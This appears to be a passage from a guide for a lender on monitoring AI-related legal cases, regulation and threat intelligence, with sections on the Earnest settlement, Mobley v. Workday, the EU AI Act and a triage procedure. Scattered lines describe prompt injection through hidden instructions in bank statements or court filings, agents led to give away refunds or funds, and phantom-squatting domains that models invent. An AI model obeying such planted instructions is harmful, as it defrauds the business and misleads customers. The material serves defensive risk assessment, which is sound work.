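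Under ECOA, the limitation period (the deadline for bringing a claim) is generally five years. Someone whom a lender refuses in December 2026 could therefore sue until December 2031, nearly three years after the next president takes office. By then, a later CFPB could have restored the effects test, or the Supreme Court could have settled the matter either way. The FTC has already reversed its policy once, abandoning its unfair-discrimination theory less than four years after first adopting it in an October 2022 settlement with Passport.

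Hiring claims expire much faster, since a rejected applicant normally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC. Each decision therefore stops being a federal risk fairly soon, but the ranking tool processes 6,000 applications a year, so some decisions are always recent enough to challenge.

The lender should therefore record the chance of federal action separately from the chance that its AI harms people, and lower only the chance of federal action when an agency abandons a legal theory. The chance of harm will also become harder to estimate, because fewer federal investigations into unequal results will mean fewer complaints that describe how those results came about. A year without new cases from the CFPB or the FTC would therefore be very weak evidence that scoring models have become fairer.

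## State authorities, private lawsuits and European regulators

State authorities and private claimants can still bring the kinds of cases that federal agencies no longer pursue, and European regulators work under different laws. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can usually sue a company over unfair or deceptive practices without a law specific to AI. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell said in an April 2024 advisory that existing consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws cover automated decisions. Her office settled with a lender in July 2025.

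### The Earnest settlement

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) summarises the case against Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans and, until 2020, also made personal loans. Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the full terms and is probably the most useful legal document for whoever owns the example lender's scoring model.

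| What the state alleged | What the lender should check |
|---|---|
| Earnest scored refinancing applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones | Does the scoring model use averages for a school, postcode or other group? |
| It automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before considering ability to repay | Does any rule reject people before the model scores them? |
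| It built a newer model partly to replicate arbitrary earlier decisions | Whose past decisions did the supplier train on? |
| It gave some applicants wrong or vague reasons for refusal | Can the lender's letters state every reason the model might have? |
| It never tested its models for unequal results | Has anyone tested the bought model? |

Earnest's refusal letters were faulty partly because staff picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out education factors that had lowered the score. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons, but it sometimes produced no specific one, and an employee then had to guess why the scoring model had refused the applicant. The lender can check its own system for the same fault in an afternoon by comparing the scoring model's inputs with the reasons its letters can give.

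Earnest agreed to test its models every year and after events such as a model update. For the lender's scoring model, the same terms would require at least two tests a year, one after each retraining. Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models with their training data and test results, keep records of each decision for four years, and have a way to check every reason it gives. It may no longer use college default rates or school rankings, and it must report to the state for about four years.

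The lender's second intelligence question is whether an authority has acted against a lender over a bought scoring model. The Earnest case is close, but Earnest appears to have built its own models. Failing to test matters just as much with a bought model. If the chief credit officer renews the scoring contract in June without a right to test, the lender will have accepted the same lack of testing.

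No court examined the evidence, but the state's investigators had read Earnest's internal chats, so their account is stronger than a typical complaint. The payment doesn't indicate how many people Earnest harmed, because the attorney general can spend the money as she sees fit. Some of the alleged conduct ended nearly eight years before the settlement, when Earnest stopped using the college default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017. The lender should therefore keep records of models it has retired.

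Massachusetts based part of its case on disparate impact under federal credit law, a theory the CFPB has since rejected. The state also relied on its own ban on unfair practices, and the duty to give accurate reasons hasn't changed.

### Suits over chatbots

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

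These suits are against a developer, and the lender's agent discusses only loan accounts, so most of the alleged harms are unlikely to arise there. But people in debt are sometimes desperate, and a few of the lender's 400,000 borrowers will probably mention suicide to the agent. The agent should pass those conversations to a trained person, and staff should test that it does. The suits also concern how OpenAI described its product, so whoever corrects the lender's claim of "accurate answers" should also look for the word "safe".

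### State rules on hiring and credit decisions

Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools. Employers have to keep the tools' data for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested the tools for bias. The lender has no test results for its ranking tool, which would count against it in court.

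California's privacy regulations require many businesses to notify people about automated technology that makes significant decisions about them, and often to let them opt out. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations matter mostly for the ranking tool, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the loan data that federal financial privacy law already covers. They apply to technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement, which the tool probably does for applicants below the cut-off, since no recruiter sees them.

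Colorado passed a broad law on AI in lending, hiring and other important decisions in 2024. It postponed that law, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one that is expected to take effect in January 2027. Many online guides still describe the 2024 version, so the lender's lawyer should work from the new text.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but also mentions a state audit that criticised the city's enforcement. The bias audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so passing it would not answer the lender's question about older applicants. Mills also reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

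The federal government wants to override some state laws. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy also treats conflicting state laws as displaced by federal law, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download*. The lender should still follow each state law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The FTC's argument would have little effect on duties to notify people or keep records, because those duties don't require anyone to change a model's output.

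### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools and got none of them. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the court's July ruling, recounts an application he submitted at 12:55 a.m. and the employer rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company.

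Mobley sued the supplier, Workday, and not the employers. Workday answered that it only sells software, and that the laws he relied on cover employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it lacked detail, but let him file an amended one.

His new complaint argued that Workday was acting as an agent of employers, the theory that has kept the case going. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination at work define "employer" to include an employer's agent. A company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates part of its traditional hiring role to it. Proskauer, a law firm, explains that Lin found the theory plausible because Workday's customers had allegedly let its tools reject candidates or advance them to interview. The developer of a spreadsheet that sorts applicants exactly as a recruiter instructs would presumably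 not be an agent.

Lin rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate, leaving only the disparate impact claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case. The private suit has continued despite the EEOC's change of policy.

| Date | What happened |
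|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lin allowed the agent theory to proceed |
| May 2025 | She provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim |
| May 2026 | A magistrate judge decided which evidence Workday must hand over |
| June 2026 | Lin allowed claims under California law and a new disability allegation |
| July 2026 | She refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim |
| September 2026 | The plaintiffs asked to represent wider classes of applicants |
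| November 2026 | Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group |
| 9 March 2027 | Lin is due to hear both requests |

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gives a detailed history of the case up to December 2025. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the early appeal that Lin refused, which concerned the unsettled question of whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law. HR Dive reports that Workday relies on the two appeals court rulings against such claims. Workday can raise the question again after a final judgment, so the age claim could still fail for a reason unrelated to how Workday's software works.

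The June ruling extended the case in two ways. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin held that Workday could be liable under California law for what it did at its headquarters there, even towards applicants in other states. She also allowed a claim that the software detects signs of disability, such as employment gaps. The lender should therefore find out where the supplier of its ranking tool is based and whether the tool penalises career gaps. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was a direct employer because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. The case now depends mainly on the agent theory.

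If the plaintiffs win on that theory, applicants will be able to sue the supplier as well as the employer. The lender will still be responsible for its own hiring.

### What nobody has proved

No court has found that Workday's tools disadvantage any group, that they kept anyone from being hired, or that Workday acted as an employer's agent.

Mobley's many rejections suggest bias less strongly than they first appear to. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer per 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be less than 1 in 2,000. But popular jobs attract far more applicants, and at one offer per 50 applications,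 the probability would be about 13%, even without bias.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's November filings. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. After more than three years of litigation, the plaintiffs' evidence still has serious gaps. Their expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

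Another of Workday's arguments is less convincing. The company says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a case because employers turned them down, so their outcomes would look similar whether or not the tool was biased. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at the same employer before and after it enabled the feature.

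### From complaint to evidence

A complaint is evidence that someone has made a claim. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss it, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" A headline that a judge has let an AI bias case proceed may therefore justify a higher estimate of legal cost, but it isn't evidence that ranking tools discriminate.

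Better evidence can come from discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. Discovery can reach records that a company would never release, while incident databases contain only what people chose to publish or submit. An expert could use applicants' ages, qualifications, scores and outcomes to test whether a tool ranked older people below equally qualified younger ones.

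Workday's filings contain details that an incident record would probably lack. The dispute covers three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. A news report about "Workday's AI" could therefore concern any of the three, including one that a given employer never used.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data in discovery, because its lawyers selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The data stayed protected even though a fact sheet mentioned the testing. A buyer therefore learns very little from a supplier's statement that it tests for bias, and the supplier now has another reason not to share the results. The lender can't count on the same protection for its own test of the ranking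 tool if it uses the result to set the cut-off, since that would be a business purpose.

The plaintiffs could not get employers' applicant data through Workday either. CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes this to a contract clause under which customers own their data. The plaintiffs have subpoenaed other companies for data, so an employer can face a demand in a case against its supplier. The lender should make sure it can export a list of everyone its tool ranked, showing each person's score and whether the tool hid them.

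Courts can also seal sensitive evidence, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees much of it. An analyst should check the docket (the court's list of filings) before each quarterly review and give most weight to expert reports and rulings on evidence.

### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The provider is usually the company that developed the system. High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and ranking job applicants. A company that only uses such a system must inform the provider and the authorities if it identifies a serious incident.

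Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days after a death, and 15 days for other cases. Unlawful discrimination by a scoring model could fall under the 15-day rule, because the definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition doesn't include near misses. If a customer service agent invents a fee waiver, this would not normally have to be reported, since such agents are not usually high-risk.

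The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring until 2 December 2027. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty for these uses will probably start then too.

Even after that, the lender may never see a report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities have no mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly. Some will also contain trade secrets or personal data. If the scoring company sells the same product in Europe, the lender's best option is a contract clause that requires the company to disclose any report it files about that product.

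### European decisions on automated credit

European data protection law already produces public decisions on automated credit checks. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after such a check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. The explanation could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

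In autumn 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings and then failed to explain the decisions properly when the customers asked.

Neither decision binds a lender with only US customers. But authorities in Massachusetts and Hamburg, working under different laws, both objected to poor explanations of automated refusals, so the lender has good reason to check its refusal letters soon, and doing so takes little effort.

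### A watch list for the lender

| Jurisdiction | What to watch | When | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts and other states | New settlements over credit models or refusal letters | Monthly, and before the June contract renewal | Chief credit officer |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 | Head of personnel |
| Federal court in California | The Mobley hearing, then expert evidence on age | 9 March 2027 | Head of personnel |
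| Colorado | Final duties and start date of the replacement law | Before January 2027 | Legal team |
| Connecticut and New York City | First cases under SB 5; stricter enforcement of bias audits | Quarterly, if the lender hires there | Head of personnel |
| States suing OpenAI | Rulings on how the company described ChatGPT's safety | Quarterly | Head of customer service |
| European Union | Any further change to the high-risk start date; new decisions on credit refusals | Twice a year | Legal team |

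## Triage: how to judge and rank incoming items

Triage means sorting items by how much attention they deserve and recording what the team did with each. A lender that follows all the sources described so far will receive well over a thousand items a week, and almost none will concern its three AI systems. The procedure below starts with quick checks that remove most items before anyone spends ten minutes on them.

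| Step | Question | Established practice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove duplicates | Do several reports rest on the same evidence? | Yes |
| 2. Match to the inventory | Could this happen to anything the lender runs? | For software versions. Matching by intended use and permitted actions is new |
| 3. Rate the source | Who knows this, and is it likely to be true? | Yes, with the Admiralty code |
| 4. Judge relevance | Would it change the threat model or answer an intelligence requirement? | Partly. The test is a synthesis |
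| 5. Judge urgency | What happens if nobody looks at it before the next review? | For flaws with a CVE number. The rest is a synthesis |
| 6. Assign an outcome | Discard, watch, refer, review the threat model or act now? | No. The five outcomes are a synthesis, modelled on SSVC |
| 7. Record the reason | Would a colleague understand the decision in six months? | Yes |

Nobody has tested the seven steps together, so a team that adopts them should expect to adjust them.

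### Ten articles can rest on one source

On 30 December 2025 the threat-intelligence firm Koi Security published a report on DarkSpectre, an alleged Chinese hacking operation that worked through browser extensions. Within days the story seemed well supported. *DarkSpectre Malware Hit 8.8M Browsers via Malicious Extensions* (Underhill, 2026), *DarkSpectre malware infects 8.8 million users via browser extensions* (Çelebi, 2026) and *DarkSpectre Malware Campaign Infected 8.8 Million Chrome, Edge & Firefox Users* (HotHardware) all covered it. A government alert, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026), states that the council "has observed" the campaign.

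But all three articles credit Koi, and the alert's only reference is Koi's blog post, so an analyst who counted five sources would have had only one. The alert is the easiest to misread, because a government issued it and the word "observed" suggests officials had seen the attacks themselves. The government also told readers to block malicious domains and pass the warning on to subsidiaries and partners.

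To remove duplicates, the analyst traces each report back to whoever examined the software, the documents or the victims, and counts reports that lead to the same person or team as one item. Reports that share an unusual figure, such as 8.8 million, probably have the same origin. The same rule applies to database entries. For example, OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026) is a machine-written summary of research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, so the entry and the research count as one item.

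A later article can add to the original report by checking it. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* checked Koi's list of technical traces, with help from an AI tool, before building on it, and judged eight of the 15 domains legitimate. Blocking every domain on the list would therefore have been a mistake. The finding doesn't show that Koi's account of the campaign was wrong, because malware often contacts legitimate sites.

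### The MeetingTV case

MeetingTV, a videoconferencing start-up, was one company whose domains appeared in Koi's report. It alleges that the report led security companies to block its services, and it sued Koi on 18 March 2026. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) gives both sides.

Koi had already corrected the report on 12 February, removing one MeetingTV domain and saying it had no evidence linking that domain to the hackers. MeetingTV's chief executive says the blocks continued. He wrote to many security vendors, and most either didn't reply or indicated that their business customers would expect the block to stay. By early June some vendors had lowered their rating of the domain from malicious to medium risk.

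MeetingTV blames AI, arguing that a browser extension central to Koi's reasoning matches none of the extension IDs in the report. That mismatch could point to an AI-generated error or another flaw in the analysis. Koi uses AI in its products, but Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI produced the error. Koi responds that its research is protected speech, that it never called MeetingTV the attacker, and that vendors may have had other reasons for the blocks, including separate research by the security firm Proofpoint. CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* reports that Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April, is also a defendant. The case appears to be undecided.

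Coverage of the lawsuit then introduced another error. ThreatCluster's *MeetingTV Sues Koi Security Over AI-Generated Espionage Claims*, a machine-written summary of several news stories, states as fact that Koi generated the report with an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) instead attributes the claim to MeetingTV.

For the lender, the main lesson is that corrections spread more slowly than the original claim. Its log should link to the original report, and the analyst should reopen that link before acting on any entry more than a few weeks old. Any block should also have an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody decides to renew it.

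### What a keyword filter misses

In the second step, the lender compares each item with the inventory. A program can do this for software flaws by checking product names and versions. For incidents and attacks, the lender has to compare intended use, inputs and permitted actions, which a keyword filter does poorly.

The titles that Atherton lists for Incidents 1471 to 1592 provide a small test. Four of these 122 incidents matter most to the lender: the hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition, Meta's support bot, the trading bot that sent away $200,000, and Eightfold's scoring of job applicants. A filter for "bank" or "loan", which a lender might well try first, finds none of them. It lets through three others:

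- a fake loan advertisement that used an Italian journalist's face
- a law firm's bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors, because "bankruptcy" contains "bank"
- an Indian tribunal's ruling that relied on invented precedents, because one party was a bank

Adding "prompt", "support" and "hiring" to the filter catches all four useful titles. The filter then also returns titles about a robotaxi on light-rail tracks ("prompting" its passenger to get out), a capsized support boat and videos of voters supporting a politician in Kosovo. Four useful titles out of the ten returned would be acceptable, but choosing the extra words required reading the titles first, and the title of the next important incident will probably contain different words. With so few new titles each week, the lender should read them all.

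### Rating the source and the claim

The Admiralty code gives each item a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the claim's credibility. It began in British naval intelligence, and NATO countries still use it.

| Source | | Claim | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
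| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can report a false or unsupported claim, so the analyst has to record exactly which claim the ratings cover. "MeetingTV sued Koi" might get B1, since a usually reliable news outlet reports it and court filings confirm it. "An AI system invented the link to MeetingTV" might get C3, because it comes from a party to the lawsuit and lacks direct evidence. Rating the whole article B1 would treat that allegation as confirmed.

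A rating of 1 requires independent confirmation, which is rarer than one might expect. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the threat feeds of two leading commercial vendors. For 22 hacking groups both claimed to track, the overlap between their lists averaged only 2.5% to 4%. When both listed the same trace, one vendor was on average a month behind the other. The study is six years old and covers attacks on ordinary computers, but it is a good reason not to mark a claim as doubtful merely because a second feed doesn't contain it.

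The researchers also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than one would think. They mostly wanted to save analysts' time, and they judged feeds informally rather than by measuring them. The lender can do slightly better by counting, every six months, how many items from each source were not discarded. It can then drop any source with a count of zero, unless that source reports rare but serious events.

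The Admiralty code doesn't require a CVE number or an attacker, so it suits AI items better than the other borrowed methods. But it covers only whether a claim is true. A court's finding that one employer's ranking tool disadvantaged older applicants could be rated A1 and still be weak evidence about the lender's tool, which has different training data and a different cut-off. A legal document's weight is also separate from the reliability of its allegations.

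### Relevance, and how far one item should move a likelihood

An item is relevant if it would add a line to the threat model, change one of the model's cells, or answer one of the three intelligence requirements. The cell is often a likelihood, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much it should change. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will use hidden instructions to steal refunds from it in the next year. A confidential alert then reports that this has happened to another lender's agent. The analyst estimates a 60% chance of such an alert if the lender is going to suffer this theft within the year, because criminals would probably already be using the method, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

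new likelihood = (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

If a successful attack would cost $10,000 on average, the expected yearly loss rises from $1,000 to $2,500. A control that costs $2,000 a year and reliably stops the attack wasn't worth buying before, but now it is.

Source quality affects the two estimates. An anonymous blog post might be almost as likely to appear if the attack isn't spreading (say, 20%) as if it is (30%), so it would raise the likelihood only to about 14%.

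Duplicates distort the estimate much more. The alert multiplies the odds by three (60% ÷ 20%). If the analyst treated two articles that copied it as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 27 and reach a likelihood of 75%, based on a single attack.

The method is less helpful where the threat model lists "Unknown", as it does for the ranking tool. If the starting likelihood could be from 10% to 50%, evidence of the same strength would raise it to between 25% and 75%. The lender would learn much more from testing the tool.

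### Urgency for flaws with a CVE number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree: the analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers lead to an action instead of a score. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019. CISA's general version, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, asks about five things:

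- whether anyone is exploiting the flaw
- how much control an attacker gains
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
- how much essential work depends on the product
- what harm the public could suffer

The outcome is Track, Track* (track more closely), Attend (involve supervisors and fix sooner than usual) or Act (involve leadership and fix as soon as possible).

A shorter tree came with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive of 10 June. It leads straight to deadlines, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out in 16 rows. They condense to this, where "listed" means that the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and "exposed" means that untrusted people can reach the system over a public network:

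| | Not listed, not exposed | Not listed, exposed | Listed, not exposed | Listed, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to automate, partial control | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Hard to automate, total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

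The forensic check is to find out whether an attacker has already got in. Federal civilian agencies must follow these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services. The lender doesn't have to, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA encourages everyone to adopt something similar. Doing so would take little work, since for each CVE number CISA publishes the answers to every question except exposure.

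The Langflow flaw from March shows the benefit. It let strangers run code on the server without logging in, so an attacker could presumably automate the attack and gain total control. For an exposed server, the tree would have given the lender a three-day deadline from the start, before CISA listed the flaw. Federal agencies got two weeks after the listing, under the rules of the time.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, publishes new scores daily. *Assessing Vulnerability Risks*, from the US health insurance agency CMS, contrasts EPSS with CVSS, the older 0-to-10 severity score. The two can rank flaws differently because many attackers may target a moderate flaw while ignoring a severe one.

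Several flaws with low EPSS scores can together carry a substantial chance of exploitation. If the lender's agent relied on 20 components that each had a flaw with a 2% score, and the flaws were independent, the chance that attackers somewhere would try to exploit at least one of them within a month would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This figure covers attacks on any target, not just the lender.

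*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) tests how well the scores work for a hypothetical team that can examine only 5% of new flaws, chosen 30 days after publication. It then checks which flaws CISA added to its list of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

| | Flaws published March to December 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the team could examine | 1,919 | 758 |
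| Flaws CISA listed later | 40 | 11 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

EPSS clearly outperformed CVSS in the first period. In the second, the numbers are too small to show which was better. The CVSS result in that period also depended on how the researchers broke ties, because so many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that the score alone could not decide most of the places in the ranking. Even in EPSS's better period, using it meant examining about 120 flaws for each one that CISA later listed.

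The test may make EPSS look worse than it is. It used version 4, and version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, reports that accuracy rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect prediction scores 1. CISA's list is also a narrow measure of exploitation. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month, far more than CISA adds.

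Still, a low score is only weak evidence that a flaw won't be exploited. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems, including CVSS, SSVC and EPSS, on 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited had an EPSS score above 50% at any time before the listing. Scores can also change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo cite CVE-2025-68613, whose EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days. The lender should use SSVC to set the deadline and shorten it if the EPSS score rises sharply.

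### Urgency without a CVE number or an attacker

Neither method works well for most AI problems. EPSS only scores flaws that have a CVE number, and it has nothing to predict when there is no attacker. SSVC will produce an answer, but it can be absurd. Suppose a lender's ranking tool places qualified older applicants low. The analyst would enter "not listed", "not exposed", "hard to automate" and "partial control". Under SSVC's decision tree, the lender could then wait for the next major upgrade.

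Hidden instructions in a bank statement fit the tree a little better, because borrowers are outsiders who can reach the agent. The tree might set a 14-day deadline, but it is built for cases where the supplier has a fix. For prompt injection, the choice is usually between narrowing the agent's permissions and requiring more staff approval.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) proposes a scoring system for AI risks to fill this gap. It sorts failures from more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups, multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and setting, and simulates the uncertainty. A composite score is probably the wrong way to fill the gap, because most of the inputs would be the analyst's guesses and the head of personnel could not tell from a result of 7.3 what to do or by when.

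SSVC's basic idea, a few questions that lead to an action, is more useful here than its particular questions. For items without a CVE number, the lender could ask:

1. Could the harm already be happening here?
2. How many people or dollars could it affect before the next scheduled review?
3. Could the lender undo the harm afterwards?
4. Does an outside date, such as a contract renewal or a hearing, force a decision?

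Suppose an expert report in a lawsuit shows that a hiring tool much like the lender's hides qualified older applicants. The same harm could already be happening at the lender. Its tool ranks 6,000 applicants a year, so about 1,500 people would pass through it before the next quarterly review, and a rejection is hard to reverse once someone else has the job. The head of personnel should hear about the report that week, even though it involves no attacker, security flaw or CVE number.

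### Five outcomes and a log

| Outcome | When it applies | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | Nothing in the inventory matches, or no decision could change | Records the reason in a few words |
| Watch | It could matter, but the evidence is weak or the lender lacks a component the attack needs | Notes what would change the decision, and a date to look again |
| Refer | Another team already handles this kind of problem | Sends it to a named person and checks that they received it |
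| Review the threat model | The claim is credible and would change a line | Gives the system's owner two weeks to decide |
| Act now | Harm may be under way, or waiting for the next review would be costly | Phones the owner the same day, who can switch off a function |

An analyst should not automatically discard an item just because its source has a low rating. If an anonymous post describes an attack that would empty the refund budget tonight, the analyst can spend ten minutes trying it on a copy of the agent, which is often better than a long argument about the source's credibility.

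"Watch" is the outcome most likely to go wrong, because it lets a team avoid deciding. An entry without both a date and a trigger has in effect been discarded. The technique for harvesting passwords from an agent's documents is a good "watch" item because a proposal to connect the agent to the staff handbook is a clear trigger.

The July item on phantom squatting could produce this log entry. In this attack, criminals register web addresses that language models tend to make up, then wait for people to visit them.

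| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers register domains that language models invent, and use them to steal passwords |
| Original source | Unit 42. The OECD entry is a copy |
| Match | Customer service agent, which can put links in its answers |
| Rating | B2: experienced researchers, no independent confirmation yet |
| Relevance | New path: the agent sends a borrower to a criminal's website |
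| Urgency | Moderate. Staff have seen no invented links in the chats they review |
| Outcome | Review the threat model. Owner: the engineer who runs the agent. Due in two weeks |
| Reason | Cheap to prevent by allowing only links from a fixed list |

Recording the reason for a decision matters most when an item is discarded. If an attack succeeds next year, the lender will want to know whether it had seen a warning and why it set the warning aside. A log also lets a second analyst repeat 20 old decisions without seeing the outcomes. If the two analysts disagree on more than a few, the definitions need revising.

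### How much time triage takes

Martinuz and Ceravolo count 16,255 CVE records for the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,260 a week. The volumes for the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database are their recent growth rates. The remaining volumes and all the times in this table are assumptions.

| Source | New items a week | Time to skim each | Share worth a closer look | Time for a closer look | Minutes a week |
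|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | 1,260 | None (a program matches them) | 1% | 5 minutes | 63 |
| OECD monitor | 160 | 10 seconds | 5% | 10 minutes | 107 |
| AI Incident Database | 14 | 20 seconds | 10% | 10 minutes | 19 |
| Legal news, supplier notices, sector alerts | 20 | 1 minute | 20% | 15 minutes | 80 |
| ATLAS | One release a month | | | | 15 |
| **Total** | | | | | **284** |

That is nearly five hours a week, which one analyst can manage alongside other work. Spending five minutes on every item would take about 120 hours a week, the work of three full-time people.

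The total is most sensitive to the first row. If the component list were so vague that 5% of CVE records matched, the weekly total would rise to about nine hours. The analyst will therefore probably soon recover the time spent making the list accurate. The OECD monitor takes more time than any other source, so it is the first one to cut if the analyst falls behind.

### Letting a language model do the sorting

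A language model can read a thousand items in minutes, and it may be the only practical option for a large bank with dozens of feeds. The lender has less reason to use one, because its analyst spends only about 50 minutes a week skimming titles. If a model did the skimming and wrongly kept 5% of the roughly 180 news and legal items that don't matter, the analyst would have nine extra items to examine at ten minutes each. That would take 90 minutes, which is more time than the model saved.

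Models are more useful for work that takes a person longer, such as finding the original source behind six articles, reading a 90-page court filing for mentions of age, or drafting the log entry. They can also group reports by event. The best model in Russo and colleagues' experiment had a 2% error rate on that task.

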